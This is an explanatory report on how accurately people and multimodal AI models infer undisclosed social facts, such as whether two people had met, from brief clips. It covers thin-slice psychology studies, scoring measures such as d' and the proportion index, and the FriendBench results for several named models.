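# How well multimodal AI models can infer undisclosed social facts about people, and what should limit them

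## What it means to infer a social fact, and how accuracy is scored

Multimodal models are AI models that take in more than one kind of input, such as text, images, sound and video, and answer questions about it. *FriendBench* (Girard, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such models can tell if two people in a 20-second clip had met before or were strangers. In each clip, the two chat about a made-up choice, such as whether they would rather fly or be invisible. Every pair discusses the same type of question, so the topic reveals little and a judge has to rely on how the two people interact. Earlier studies suggest that shared laughter and quick replies are likely cues, since friends laugh together more than strangers do and listeners hear quick replies as a sign of connection. Girard and colleagues did not establish which cues the judges in their test relied on.

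An undisclosed social fact is something true about a person's relationships, standing or intentions that the person has not told the observer, such as whether they have met someone before. It need not be secret. Most of the pairs in the clips would presumably have said whether they had met if asked.

Such facts fall into three main kinds. Some concern relationships, such as whether two people are friends, relatives, a couple or colleagues, or know each other at all. Others concern status, such as which of two people at a table is the other's boss. The rest concern intentions, such as whether someone on a first date wants a second one, or whether a speaker means to mislead. The European Union's AI Act puts intentions and emotions, a related subject, into one definition. An outsider can check a marriage or a job title against records, but an intention may leave no record until the person acts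 on it.

### Inferring, looking up and reading off

A machine can also learn that two people are married without inferring anything. Face recognition software can match a face to a name, and a search on the name may turn up a wedding announcement. The clip may also contain a label, such as a caption, a name badge or the stripes on a uniform. Inference means judging from appearance, voice and behaviour when neither source is available.

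A test that allows the other routes does not measure inference alone. Girard and colleagues included each person in only one pair, so that a human judge could not recognise someone from an earlier clip, and left out recordings in which participants acted out an assigned relationship. They see no risk of recognition by the models, because the models were not trained on the test. However, the recordings come from a public dataset, so the models' general training could have included them. Most of the models scored close to guessing, so memorised clips cannot have helped them much.

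In ordinary conversation, the line between inference and disclosure is less clear. Someone who asks about the other person's mother by name has effectively disclosed the relationship, which is why the test uses hypothetical questions. A system in use can combine all the routes, so a test of inference alone understates what it could find out. The routes also need different safeguards, because removing the database prevents lookup but not inference, which needs only the clip.

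### How a model gets from a clip to an answer

A multimodal model first turns the clip into tokens, the small units of data it processes in sequence. In text, a token is a word or part of one. By default, Google's Gemini models take one frame from each second of video and turn it into 66 tokens at low resolution or 258 at higher resolution. The sound adds 32 tokens per second. At the higher resolution, a 20-second clip becomes 20 × 258 + 20 × 32 = 5,800 tokens, plus time stamps.

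Google warns that fast action may lose detail at one frame per second. A model judging a social interaction can therefore miss a half-second glance that falls between two frames. The sound track is much finer-grained, so a pause or an overlapping laugh is more likely to be captured. Developers can raise the frame rate. Several newer Gemini models also have a mode in which the model selects which frames, sound or parts of the transcript to load, which Google recommends mainly for long videos.

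The question is then added as further tokens. Girard and colleagues gave the models nearly the same instructions as their human judges: an explanation of the game, definitions of "familiar" and "strangers", and a request for one of the two labels. The models also had to give a confidence rating and a reason. A model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step it computes the probability of every possible next token given all the previous ones, without checking the answer against a record.

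The probabilities come from general training on very large datasets that incidentally include people who know each other and people who do not. Usually nobody has trained the model for the particular judgment and the prompt contains no solved examples, which researchers call zero-shot use. To build older systems, researchers labelled photographs by relationship and trained a program on those labels to do that one task. Someone who wants to know whether two people in a video are a couple now needs only the video and a question, not labelled data or technical skill.

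A model that must choose between two labels may lean towards one of them whatever the clip contains, so a good score has to be checked for that bias. The model's stated reason is also weaker evidence than it looks. In Girard and colleagues' prompt, the reason comes after the label, so unless the model reasons beforehand, the explanation cannot have produced the judgment.

### Three answer keys

Scoring a judgment requires an answer key, meaning a standard for what counts as correct. Kenny (2021), a psychologist who studies how people perceive each other, lists four ways to measure the truth about a person: the person's own report, reports by a spouse or close friends, observed behaviour, and the average rating by others. For social facts, the main choice is between a recorded fact, the person's own report, and other viewers' opinions.

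FriendBench scores answers against its source dataset, which records whether the two people in each clip already knew each other. Such a record is hard to dispute, but answers can be scored only on what it includes. Girard and colleagues had too few pairs of each type to separate friends from spouses or coworkers, so a correct answer in their test shows that a judge could tell whether two people knew each other, not how close they were.

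No register records whether people are in love, so Aloni and Bernieri (2004), in *Is Love Blind?*, had people judge how much in love couples were and compared their judgments with the couples' own scores on a love questionnaire. Intentions usually have to be checked against self-reports too. In *The Ability to Judge the Romantic Interest of Others*, Place and colleagues showed observers videos of speed dates, and only the daters could say whether they were interested. Self-reports can be wrong because people can misjudge their own feelings or answer less than truthfully.

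Viewers' opinions are the easiest answer key to collect. In *Conversational linguistic features inform social-relational inference* (2025), participants watched contestants in an episode and rated who were friends and who were rivals. The median correlation between two participants' ratings was 0.47 for friendship and 0.36 for rivalry (0 would mean no relation and 1 perfect agreement). These figures measure how much the viewers agreed, which doesn't show that their ratings were correct.

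According to Kenny, the psychologist Arie Kruglanski sees accuracy as a special case of consensus, in which one set of ratings is compared with another that researchers have chosen to treat as the standard. On this view, every answer key is somebody's opinion. This is persuasive for a trait like friendliness. It is much less persuasive for whether two people had met before a certain day, because that fact does not depend on anyone's rating, even if the record of it can be mistaken.

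A high score on one answer key is therefore weak evidence of a high score on the others. Girard and colleagues found a handful of pairs that most human judges misread in the same direction, whether they read the transcript, listened or watched. A model that copied the majority on those pairs would match viewers' opinion every time and the record never. Conversely, a model that picked up a real cue that people overlook would lose points for it if viewers' opinion were the key. Records and self-reports can also disagree, as when a couple's marriage certificate and their answers to a love questionnaire are both correct but point in opposite directions.

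### From answers to scores

The simplest score is the share of correct answers, which has to be compared with the chance level, the score expected from guessing. On a balanced two-choice question, this is 50%. The number of clips also matters. FriendBench has 96 pairs, half of them strangers, and someone answering by coin toss would get between 39 and 57 right about 95% of the time. A score of 54 out of 96, or 56%, is therefore not evidence of skill.

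Tests with different numbers of options need a common scale. Hall, Andrzejewski and colleagues (2008), in *Accuracy of judging others' traits and states*, used the proportion index, or pi, which converts a score to its equivalent on a two-choice test:

pi = P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2))

The proportion index, pi, is P(k − 1) / (1 + P(k − 2)), where P is the share of correct answers and k is the number of options. A score of 0.78 on a four-option test gives a pi of (0.78 × 3) / (1 + 0.78 × 2) = 0.91. Getting half the answers right gives a pi of 0.50 with two options, which is the score expected from guessing, but 0.83 with six.

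Many studies of personality and rapport use ratings on a scale, so they report a correlation, r, between the judges' ratings and the key instead of a share correct. Hall and colleagues convert this to 0.50 + r/2. In one of their examples, people watched 30-second videos of 32 strangers and rated how extraverted each was. The average correlation with the strangers' questionnaire scores was 0.28, which becomes 0.64, roughly as if the judges had sorted the strangers into a more and a less outgoing half and got 64% right. The same conversion gives 0.49 for the judgments of love, slightly below guessing.

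The conversion assumes two classes of equal size. When one is much larger, the result can differ noticeably from the share of cases judges would get right. The conversion also makes sense only for correlations with the truth. Applying it to the 0.47 correlation between viewers gives 0.73, which looks like accuracy but reflects only how much the viewers agree with each other.

There are further traps that no formula removes:

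- Test makers can set the difficulty. The developers of the Profile of Nonverbal Sensitivity, a well-known test with very short clips, adjusted the length of the clips until people scored about 0.75, so that figure is partly a design choice.
- A judge who rates one person on many traits can earn a good correlation just by knowing that most people are more polite than cruel. Kenny discusses this under the name stereotype accuracy. Hall and colleagues avoid it by counting only correlations across different people on the same trait.
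- Pooled judgments tend to beat single ones. In two comparisons on judging intelligence, Hall and colleagues report a pi of 0.60 for individuals and 0.65 for the group average, so a claim that a model matches "humans" has to specify which.
- Some models decline to answer. Girard and colleagues score only the answered clips and publish the share answered next to the result, which was as low as 28% for one audio model.

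The share correct has a deeper problem, which is that it mixes two things. One is discrimination, or how well a judge tells the two classes apart. The other is response bias, how far the judge leans towards one answer whatever the evidence. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate them. Take "had met" as the thing to detect. The hit rate is then the share of acquainted pairs that the judge calls acquainted, and the false-alarm rate is the share of stranger pairs that the judge wrongly calls acquainted. The function z turns each rate into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

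d' = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

A d' of 0 means that the judge cannot tell the classes apart, and higher values mean better discrimination. The judge leans towards answering "had met" when c is negative and "strangers" when it is positive. In Stanislaw and Todorov's worked example, a hit rate of 0.9332 and a false-alarm rate of 0.3085 correspond to z values of 1.50 and −0.50, so d' is 2.00 and c is −0.50.

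Three invented judges, each with 100 acquainted pairs and 100 pairs of strangers, show why this is worth the trouble.

| Judge | Acquainted pairs called acquainted | Stranger pairs called acquainted | Share correct | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 70 | 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0.00 |
| Cautious | 42 | 8 | 67% | 1.20 | 0.80 |
| Always "strangers" | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.00 | 2.58 |

The cautious judge gets fewer answers right than the balanced one but is better at telling the pairs apart. With the same d' of 1.20 and no bias toward either answer, the cautious judge would get about 73% right. If shown one acquainted pair and one pair of strangers side by side, this judge would pick the acquainted pair about 80% of the time.

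The last row needs a small correction, because z of zero is minus infinity. The most common remedy, according to Stanislaw and Todorov, adjusts only the extreme rates, changing 0 to 0.5/n and 1 to (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of clips in the class. Another, the loglinear correction, adds 0.5 to the counts of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of clips in each class. Both give a c of 2.58 here. Girard and colleagues apply the loglinear correction throughout, so d' values recalculated from their published percentages will differ slightly from theirs. d' is free of response bias only if the judge's impressions of the two classes follow normal distributions with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov consider the equal spread doubtful, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings rather than plain yes-or-no answers.

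None of these scores accounts for the base rate, which is how common the fact being inferred is in the group being judged. If only a few pairs in a hundred have met, a judge with a respectable d' can still be wrong in most of its "had met" answers.

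## What people can tell from brief clips: the thin-slice studies

Psychologists were testing whether people could make these inferences decades before anyone could test a model. They record someone, play a short clip to strangers, and compare the strangers' impressions with a fact the researchers already know. Ambady and Rosenthal (1992), in *Thin Slices of Expressive Behavior as Predictors of Interpersonal Consequences*, named such clips thin slices and set the limit at five minutes of exposure, which they admit is rather arbitrary. A multimodal model given the same clip has the same information, so the human results are the obvious benchmark for it.

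### Thirty-eight results, one average

Ambady and Rosenthal's meta-analysis combined the results of many studies into one estimate. They found nearly 100 studies and kept 44. They left out any in which judges saw or heard more than 300 seconds of a person in total, and any that checked impressions against the person's own report. The outcome had to be an objective fact, such as whether a speaker was lying, or an expert's judgment, such as a supervisor's rating of a therapist. Some studies used the same people, so the 44 yielded 38 independent results. The median study had 37 judges and 32 people on tape.

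In the typical design, judges rated each person on qualities such as warmth, anxiety or competence, without guessing the outcome. The researchers then averaged the ratings across judges and correlated the averages with the outcome. Murphy and Hall (2021), in *Capturing Behavior in Small Doses*, point out that such a correlation measures how well a clip predicts the outcome rather than how accurately anyone judged it. For example, judges who rate a therapist as cold have not concluded that his supervisor thinks poorly of him. The researchers make that connection afterwards, using the outcome data.

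All 38 correlations were positive. Their mean was 0.39 (95% confidence interval 0.34 to 0.48), which converts to about 70% correct on a two-choice test. Ambady and Rosenthal compare this with about 30% for judges who have no clip, but that 30% is the share of wrong answers in the same calculation. Judges without a clip would be guessing and would get half right, so the comparison overstates how much the clips help.

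| Outcome | Results | Mean correlation | Two-choice equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, all | 11 | 0.47 | 74% |
| Social, teaching and schools only | 6 | 0.56 | 78% |
| Social, everything else | 5 | 0.35 | 68% |
| Clinical | 11 | 0.41 | 71% |
| Deception | 16 | 0.31 | 66% |
| All | 38 | 0.39 | 70% |

The differences between social, clinical and deception studies were not statistically significant. Still, studies of teachers account for much of the high social figure, and the outcomes closest to undisclosed social facts, in the rows for other social outcomes and deception, fall below the overall mean. That mean is also higher than the median, which was 0.30. Half of the correlations lay between 0.22 and 0.52. The largest, 0.87, came from a study of depressed psychiatric patients. One of the smallest, 0.11, came from a study of how people communicate with a boss, a peer or a subordinate,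 which is about the closest the collection comes to a question about rank.

Ambady and Rosenthal also compared these figures with predictions from much richer material. The US Office of Strategic Services, the wartime intelligence agency, assessed its officers with psychological tests, interviews and practical exercises, and the results correlated 0.26 with later appraisals of their work. The median correlation across five such comparisons was 0.31. Thin slices did well by this standard, but the low correlations also show how poorly the methods of the time predicted people.

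### Does a longer clip help?

The paper is famous for finding that the length of exposure hardly mattered. Studies with under 30 seconds of exposure had a mean correlation of 0.33, and those with four to five minutes had 0.45. The groups in between ranged from 0.24 to 0.44 in no clear order, and a test found no trend.

Murphy and Hall object that this compares different studies with each other. Studies with short clips also differed from those with long clips in whom they filmed and what they asked, and these differences could easily hide an effect of length. The same problem appears in the 1992 data on speech. Across all studies, judges who saw face and body without sound did better (0.54) than judges who also heard speech (0.28). The direction reversed within the three studies that ran both versions, where judges who heard speech did better (0.42 against 0.24). None of these differences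 was statistically significant.

Comparing clips of several lengths cut from the same recordings is a cleaner test. Murphy and Hall describe a 2007 experiment by Carney, Colvin and Hall in which judges rated personality from clips of 5, 20, 45, 60 or 300 seconds. Longer clips improved judgments of extraversion and conscientiousness, and possibly agreeableness, but made no consistent difference for neuroticism or openness. After five seconds, judges did better than guessing on every trait except agreeableness, and they were only a little more accurate after five minutes than after one. *Predictive Validity of Thin-Slice Nonverbal Behavior from Social Interactions* (2019) reports five studies that compared counts of six kinds of behaviour in part of a five-minute video with counts for the whole video. Counts from one minute predicted other facts about the people somewhat less well than counts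 from the full video, but for five of the six behaviours, counts from two minutes did nearly as well.

Longer clips help, though most of the benefit comes early. Judgments can also start improving again much later. Murphy and Hall cite one experiment in which 25 to 30 minutes of video produced better personality judgments than 5 to 10 minutes. They also advise against taking clips from the very start of an interaction, because these tend to represent the rest less well.

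### Thirteen teachers

Ambady and Rosenthal (1993), in *Half a Minute*, used videotapes of 13 graduate students teaching undergraduate classes. They cut three silent ten-second clips from each tape, one each from the beginning, middle and end. Nine female undergraduates watched the clips and rated the teacher in each on 15 qualities, including confidence, warmth, honesty and anxiety, but were not asked how good the teaching was. Their combined ratings correlated 0.76 with the evaluations that the teachers' own students gave at the end of the semester. When the researchers held physical attractiveness constant, the correlation fell only to 0.74.

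With only 13 teachers, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.76 runs from roughly 0.36 to 0.92. The university's teaching centre had also picked teachers with a wide range of evaluations, from 42% to 92% of the scale, which makes the correlation larger than it would be among a more typical mix of teachers.

Ambady and Rosenthal averaged the ratings of nine judges. They report that the reliability of the ratings, meaning how closely another set of judges would reproduce them, was 0.85 for all nine judges together but only 0.36 for one. By the standard correction for unreliable measurement, a typical single judge's ratings would have correlated about 0.49 with the evaluations. On a two-choice test, that corresponds to 75% accuracy, compared with 88% for the nine judges combined.

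Student evaluations are opinions, so the study shows only that strangers' quick impressions agree with those of students who had spent a semester in the class. Both groups may have been responding to the same confident manner. Ambady and Rosenthal cite research in which student ratings correlate with how much students learn, but they did not measure learning themselves.

They repeated the study with 13 high school teachers and got a correlation of 0.68 with the principal's ratings, even though she had given every teacher a 4 or a 5 out of 5. With two-second clips, the correlation was 0.71 for the college teachers and 0.31 for the high school teachers. With five-second clips, it was 0.44 and 0.47. Correlations from samples of 13 vary erratically like this. Combining all six comparisons gives 0.59, a more reliable estimate than the original 0.76.

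### What else could inflate the 0.39

All the studies in the 1992 collection averaged over judges, so the 0.39 also overstates what one viewer could do, though nobody can say by how much. Hall and colleagues found a surprisingly small effect of averaging across the literature, although in principle it should be large, as it was for the teachers. The mean proportion index was 0.61 in 51 results scored for whole groups of judges and 0.62 in studies that scored judges individually. Where researchers had calculated both from the same clips, the group's largest lead was the five points found for intelligence.

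Publication bias is harder to estimate. Studies that find no effect often go unpublished, and all but three of the 44 studies had appeared in journals. Ambady and Rosenthal calculated that 7,110 unpublished studies averaging no effect would have to exist before the combined result stopped being significant. That is reassuring about whether an effect exists, but it does not settle how large it is. With 32 people on tape, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be statistically significant, so journals that preferred significant results would have published correlations that were too high on average. Journals cannot have applied that preference very strictly, since half of the 38 results were around 0.30 or lower.

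Rosenthal had co-authored 11 of the 38 studies, and his former students had written another 10, so Ambady and Rosenthal compared the results by research group. The mean correlation was 0.38 for Rosenthal's own studies, 0.40 for his former students' and 0.39 for the 17 from other laboratories. The effect therefore does not depend on one research group, although this comparison cannot rule out a bias that the whole field shared.

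### One judge at a time

Hall and colleagues' 2008 comparison measures individual accuracy more directly. It covers 109 published results in which researchers scored each judge's assessments of strangers against an independent standard. Converted to the proportion index, the mean was 0.72, about midway between guessing and a perfect score.

That average combines two different bodies of research. The 55 results scored as a share of correct answers averaged 0.81. Most of these tests ask about emotions, and many use posed photographs that the developers chose because nearly everyone reads them correctly. One well-known set of faces scores 0.98. The 54 results scored as correlations averaged 0.62, and in 94% of them the researchers had not selected clips for being easy to read. When Hall and colleagues compared only correlational studies with unselected clips, judgments of emotion scored 0.59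 and judgments of personality 0.61.

Hall and colleagues think that spontaneous, unselected material gives a better estimate of accuracy in daily life. A camera in a meeting room also records whatever people happen to do, so the relevant figure for machines is closer to 0.62 than to 0.72.

Within the correlational group, scores varied with what judges were asked to assess. They were 0.70 for extraversion, 0.61 for rapport between two people, 0.57 for dominance, and lowest for love, at 0.49. The dominance and love figures each come from a single study. Ambady and Rosenthal had expected roughly this ordering, because they thought brief clips would work best for qualities that show in behaviour and carry some emotion, and less well for things like intelligence or persistence. Love carries emotion, but a couple can feel it without showing it on camera.

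### The Interpersonal Perception Task

Most tests in this literature cover feelings or character, but the Interpersonal Perception Task directly tests judgments of social facts. It is a videotape, with sound, of 30 short scenes of people talking or interacting without a script. After each scene, the viewer answers a multiple-choice question about kinship, intimacy, status, competition or deception. Because the developers filmed real people in real relationships, every question has an objectively correct answer. *The interpersonal perception task-15 (IPT-15)*, by Archer and Costanzo, presents a shorter version with 15 of the scenes.

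When the developers tested the full version on 438 people, the viewers did better than chance on 28 of the 30 scenes. Hall and colleagues put the average for the two versions at 0.68 on the proportion index. On the questions with three options rather than two, 0.68 means getting about 52% right, compared with 33% by guessing.

The 0.68 is lower than the 0.78 or 0.79 that people reach on other tests with face, body and voice. Hall and colleagues suggest that this may be because the questions are less about emotion, or because the unscripted behaviour is harder to read. That figure is an average over five different kinds of question, including deception, so it does not show whether people are better at spotting a parent than a boss. That comparison requires studies of a single kind of fact.

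### Relationships: one second of laughter

The widest test of whether outsiders can recognise a relationship is *Detecting affiliation in colaughter across 24 societies* (Bryant, Fessler and colleagues, 2016). The researchers used 24 recorded conversations between American students, half between friends, who had known each other for 20 months on average, and half between people who had just met. From each conversation they cut two clips, each about one second long, in which both people laughed at once and nobody spoke. They played the clips to 966 listeners in 24 societies, from small hunter-gatherer groups to university students in industrial countries, and asked whether the two people were friends or strangers.

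The listeners were right 61% of the time. Accuracy ranged from 53% to 67% across societies, always above the 50% expected from guessing but never by a wide margin. Listeners also tended to assume that female pairs were friends, giving that answer for 70% of them, compared with 46% of male pairs and 49% of mixed pairs. American listeners recognised female friends 95% of the time but got fewer than half of the female strangers right, so their high score for friends partly reflects this tendency.

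Bryant and his colleagues also examined which features of the laughs listeners were responding to. Laughs with shorter bursts and less regular pitch and loudness were more likely to be judged as coming from friends, and these acoustic features accounted for 43% of the variation in how often listeners called a clip friendly. Such features are typical of spontaneous rather than polite laughter. In a further experiment, the researchers created artificial pairs by combining laughs from people in different pairs of friends, and did the same with strangers. Listeners judged these much as they had judged the real pairs, so they were apparently inferring friendship from how freely each person laughed, not from how in tune the two were with each other. That inference works only as long as people laugh more freely with friends.

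Bryant, Wang and Fusaroli (2020), in *Recognizing affiliation in colaughter and cospeech*, tested whether people can tell friends from strangers better by their laughter than by their speech. They took moments from the same conversations when both people talked at once and played them, mixed with the laughs, to 108 students in California. The students judged the relationship more accurately from laughter, even though the speech clips were twice as long. The words alone didn't help, since people who read the transcripts identified 61% of the friends as friends but also 59% of the strangers. When the researchers sped up some of the clips, listeners answered "friends" more often but were no more accurate, so at least one thing that makes people sound close doesn't indicate whether they are.

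The main weakness of both studies is that they use laughs from the same 24 conversations between pairs of young Americans, however many listeners take part. They show that people around the world hear the same thing in these laughs, but not how well anyone would judge laughs recorded elsewhere.

### Status: who outranks whom

Evidence on status is sparse. Only two of the 109 results that Hall and colleagues collected concerned it. *Who is the boss and who is not?* (Schmid Mast and Hall, 2004) is the most direct study of whether people can judge status. It used photographs of 48 university employees, both faculty and staff, each interacting with a coworker. One group of 108 viewers rated the status of the two people in each photograph relative to each other, and another group of 60 rated the photographed employees one by one.

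Viewers were able to assess status in both versions. Schmid Mast and Hall then measured a range of behavioural and appearance cues in the photographs. For each cue, they tested whether viewers relied on it (people who displayed it got higher ratings) and whether it was valid (people who displayed it had higher status). Viewers could rely on a cue that wasn't valid, such as upright posture in a workplace where the bosses slouch. On the whole, though, viewers relied more on the cues that were more closely related to actual status. Viewers used somewhat different cues for women and for men.

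A photograph doesn't capture voice or movement, so this success can't have come from how the two people talked to each other. Some of it may have come from their clothes, which can indicate a job as plainly as a badge does. All the employees worked at universities, and the cues that go with rank there may not apply in a hospital or on a building site.

The other figures are less encouraging. The 0.57 is for dominance, which is a trait, while status is a position, and a shy professor still outranks an overbearing research assistant. The 0.11 in the 1992 collection, for communication with a boss, a peer or a subordinate, was not distinguishable from zero. People may judge rank reasonably well when they can see both parties and their surroundings, and badly when they have only one person's manner to judge from, but nobody has tested this on the same set of people.

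### Intentions: speed dates and lies

In *The Ability to Judge the Romantic Interest of Others*, 54 students in Indiana watched clips from 24 speed dates filmed in Berlin. After each three-minute date, both people had privately written down whether they wanted to meet again. The students saw 10-second and 30-second clips from the beginning, middle and end, and judged for each clip whether the man and the woman were each interested. None of the students understood German, so they could go only by faces, bodies and tone of voice.

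The men had said yes in 41% of the dates and the women in 33%. The researchers therefore set the chance level at 52% for men and 56% for women, which is how often an observer who knew these rates and guessed in proportion to them would be right. The observers were clearly better than chance for men and only just better for women. The observer's sex and the length of the clip (10 or 30 seconds) made no difference. Clips from the beginning of a date were the hardest to judge, possibly because the daters had not yet made up their minds.

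Always guessing "not interested" is a tougher comparison than the one the researchers chose. It would have been right about 59% of the time for men and 67% for women, which is better than the observers did at judging women. The observers did pick up a signal. They guessed "interested" about 60% of the time, and guessing at random at that rate would have been right about 48% of the time for men and 47% for women. But they lost much of the benefit by greatly overestimating how often people were interested.

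Accuracy varied much more between daters than between observers' conditions. Observers read 11 of the 24 men and 11 of the 24 women better than chance could explain, but they misread five of the women more than 80% of the time. Guessing would be wrong about half the time, so errors this frequent mean that something in the clips was misleading. The researchers propose that women evolved to conceal their intentions for longer because they have more to lose from a poor choice of partner. Ordinary politeness would produce the same result if women were friendly to men they did not want to see again and observers mistook the friendliness for interest.

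Liars try to hide their intentions, and people are very poor at detecting lies. Hall and colleagues left lie detection out of their comparison because Bond and DePaulo had already covered it in a 2006 meta-analysis. Across 292 groups of judges in that meta-analysis, people correctly judged whether a statement was a lie or the truth 54% of the time. With so many judges, this is certainly above chance, but only by four percentage points. If the judges had no bias towards either answer, d' would be about 0.2.

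Ambady and Rosenthal's figure for detecting deception is equivalent to 66%, well above the 54% based on individual verdicts. The most likely reason is that they averaged ratings over many judges before correlating them with the truth. They also note that the share of correct answers in deception studies rarely exceeds 65%. The 54% is the relevant human figure when deciding whether to trust one viewer, or one answer from a model, about whether somebody is lying.

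### People who are hard for anyone to read

The observers who misread the five women were American students who could not follow the daters' German, but this probably does not explain their errors. Place, Todd and colleagues (2012), in *Judging romantic interest of others from thin slices is a cross-cultural ability*, showed the speed dates to observers in the United States, China and Germany and found roughly equal accuracy in all three countries. Some daters were easy to read for observers from every country, while others were consistently hard, even for viewers who shared their culture and language.

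As with the laughter, observers in several countries judged people from only one. Murphy and Hall report that the vast majority of thin-slice research involves White participants of European or American background, most of them young adults or children, so there is little evidence on how well anybody reads people outside that group. A machine's good performance on the standard recordings is likewise little evidence of how well it reads anyone else.

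Human accuracy is a rather low standard for machines. On unselected clips, ordinary viewers score between the mid-fifties and about 70% on two-choice questions, depending on what is asked. A model that "matches humans" may therefore be wrong about one pair in three when telling friends from strangers, and about nearly one speaker in two when telling liars from truthful speakers. Accuracy this low cannot support a verdict on one person, though it can still sort a large group better than chance.

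In the study of the 13 college teachers, hand fidgeting correlated −0.70 with the students' evaluations but only −0.39 with the judges' overall impression. If this pattern holds in larger samples, such clips contain more information than human judges use, and a system that counts these movements exactly could predict the evaluations more accurately than they do.

A model trained on viewers' answers would repeat their mistakes about the five misread women. Even for a model trained on the daters' own decisions, the first seconds of a date may contain no useful evidence, since the person on the screen may not have decided yet.

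## Can models tell friends from strangers? Tests against a recorded fact

FriendBench scored people and models on the same clips against the same record, which is a fairer comparison than setting a model's score beside an old thin-slice result. The clips come from *Seamless Interaction* (2025), a Meta dataset of more than 4,000 hours of filmed conversations between two people. For the unscripted part, the organisers recruited about half of the pairs because they already knew each other, including friends, relatives, colleagues and romantic partners, and the other pairs were strangers. The answer key therefore reflects how the organisers formed each pair.

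### Keeping the topic from giving the answer away

Girard and colleagues used only the ice-breaker about a made-up choice, because in free conversation strangers tend to ask about each other's jobs and friends mention people they both know. The ice-breaker also always came first in a session, so the strangers had not yet spent an hour getting to know each other.

The test used one clip from each of 96 pairs, some from early in the conversation and some from late. The pairs came from three recording sites, with eight pairs for each combination of site, relationship and gender mix (same or mixed). Recognising the room, or assuming that a man and a woman together must be a couple, would therefore not help a judge tell friends from strangers.

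Each clip came in three versions: a transcript, the sound alone, and video with sound. Ninety-four people judged the transcripts, 94 the sound and 92 the video. The researchers recruited them online, and all were US nationals living in the United States. Each person judged 32 of the 96 clips, so between 25 and 35 people judged each version of a clip.

The control over topic is good but incomplete. The transcripts are public, in a dataset called *friend bench*, and a few of them contain hints. Two relatives discussing time travel say that they never met any of "our great grandparents", and an estimated 71% of people who read that transcript gave the right answer. In another clip, a man tells a stranger which trades he has worked in. One pair made up a story about hitting a deer instead of answering an either-or question. Such hints cannot be common, though, because people who had only the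 transcripts were right 49.9% of the time overall.

### The models and their scores

Girard and colleagues count 26 models from seven companies, but they count a model again for each type of input and each reasoning setting. There are 14 underlying models:

- **Text:** OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large, Inkling from Thinking Machines, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1.
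- **Sound:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, a preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark 1.1, Inkling, three OpenAI audio models (gpt-audio, gpt-audio-mini and gpt-audio-1.5), Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio and Qwen2.5-Omni, and Mistral's Voxtral Mini.
- **Video:** Gemini 3.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Muse Spark 1.1.

The video results, which matter most for judging multimodal models, therefore cover three models from two companies. In the table, the majority vote is the answer most of a clip's human judges chose.

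| Version | Judge | Share correct | Familiar pairs found | Stranger pairs recognised | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Average person | 49.9% | 54.6% | 45.3% | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Text | Majority vote | 51.0% | 59.6% | 42.6% | 0.05 | −0.21 |
| Text | GPT-4o mini | 56.2% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 0.54 | 1.06 |
| Sound | Average person | 56.3% | 57.2% | 55.5% | 0.32 | −0.02 |
| Sound | Majority vote | 63.5% | 64.6% | 62.5% | 0.68 | −0.03 |
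| Sound | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 39.6% | 93.8% | 1.21 | 0.86 |
| Video | Average person | 60.9% | 58.7% | 63.2% | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Video | Majority vote | 71.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% | 1.16 | 0.06 |
| Video | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 66.7% | 41.7% | 91.7% | 1.12 | 0.77 |

No model beat chance on the transcripts, including GPT-4o mini, which scored 56.2%. Only three of the 26 entries were individually better than guessing, and all were Google's: Gemini 3.1 Pro on sound, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with reasoning switched off, on sound and on video.

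None of the gaps between the best model and the majority vote is statistically significant. This doesn't show that the two are equal, since the 95% interval around 66.7% runs from 57% to 75%. The comparison also slightly favors the models over the majority vote, because Girard and colleagues picked the best model in each version after seeing the scores, and the highest of a dozen noisy scores tends to be too high.

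People's accuracy rose by 6.5 percentage points from text to sound and by another 4.5 from sound to video, in a statistical model that allowed for differences between judges and between clips. The best AI score was 66.7% on both sound and video. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 66.7% on sound to 57.3% on video, and Muse Spark fell from 57.3% to 54.2%. Girard and colleagues conclude that current models make too little use of visual information. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a partial exception, as its d' rose from 0.76 to 1.12, though 96 clips are too few to tell whether the picture caused the rise. The low default frame rate, which can miss brief glances and nods, could be part of the problem.

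Extra reasoning didn't help either. With reasoning switched on, Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 63.5% to 55.2% on sound and from 66.7% to 58.3% on video.

People's accuracy varied six to seven times as much between the pairs being judged as between the judges. Scores on a social intelligence questionnaire had essentially no relation to accuracy on sound or video. The best individuals got about 75% right, but each had judged only 32 clips, and luck alone would produce some scores that high. Only one of the 92 people who watched the videos beat the majority vote.

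### The lean towards "strangers"

Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified 44 of the 48 stranger pairs but only 20 of the 48 familiar pairs, so its hit rate is 20/48 and its false-alarm rate is 4/48. With the loglinear correction, these become 20.5/49 = 0.418 and 4.5/49 = 0.092, and the z values are −0.21 and −1.33. So d' is −0.21 + 1.33 = 1.12, and c is −½(−0.21 − 1.33) = 0.77.

The human majority had nearly the same d', 1.16, but a c of only 0.06. The model could tell the two kinds of pair apart about as well as the majority, but it needed much stronger evidence before it would answer "familiar". With the same d' and no such bias, it would get about 71% right. Its 66.7% accuracy therefore understates how much information it extracts from the clips, and anyone with some labelled examples could make up the difference by moving the threshold.

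One possible explanation is that the models have learned that most people are strangers. Girard and colleagues doubt this, because the lean towards one answer differs too much between models. On transcripts, Mistral Large called almost nine in ten pairs familiar, while most other models strongly favoured "strangers". Voxtral Mini called every pair familiar. Gemini 3.5 Flash leaned towards "familiar" when it had only the sound (c = −0.48) and towards "strangers" when it also had the picture. Each model received only one wording of the question, so some of these leans might change with another prompt.

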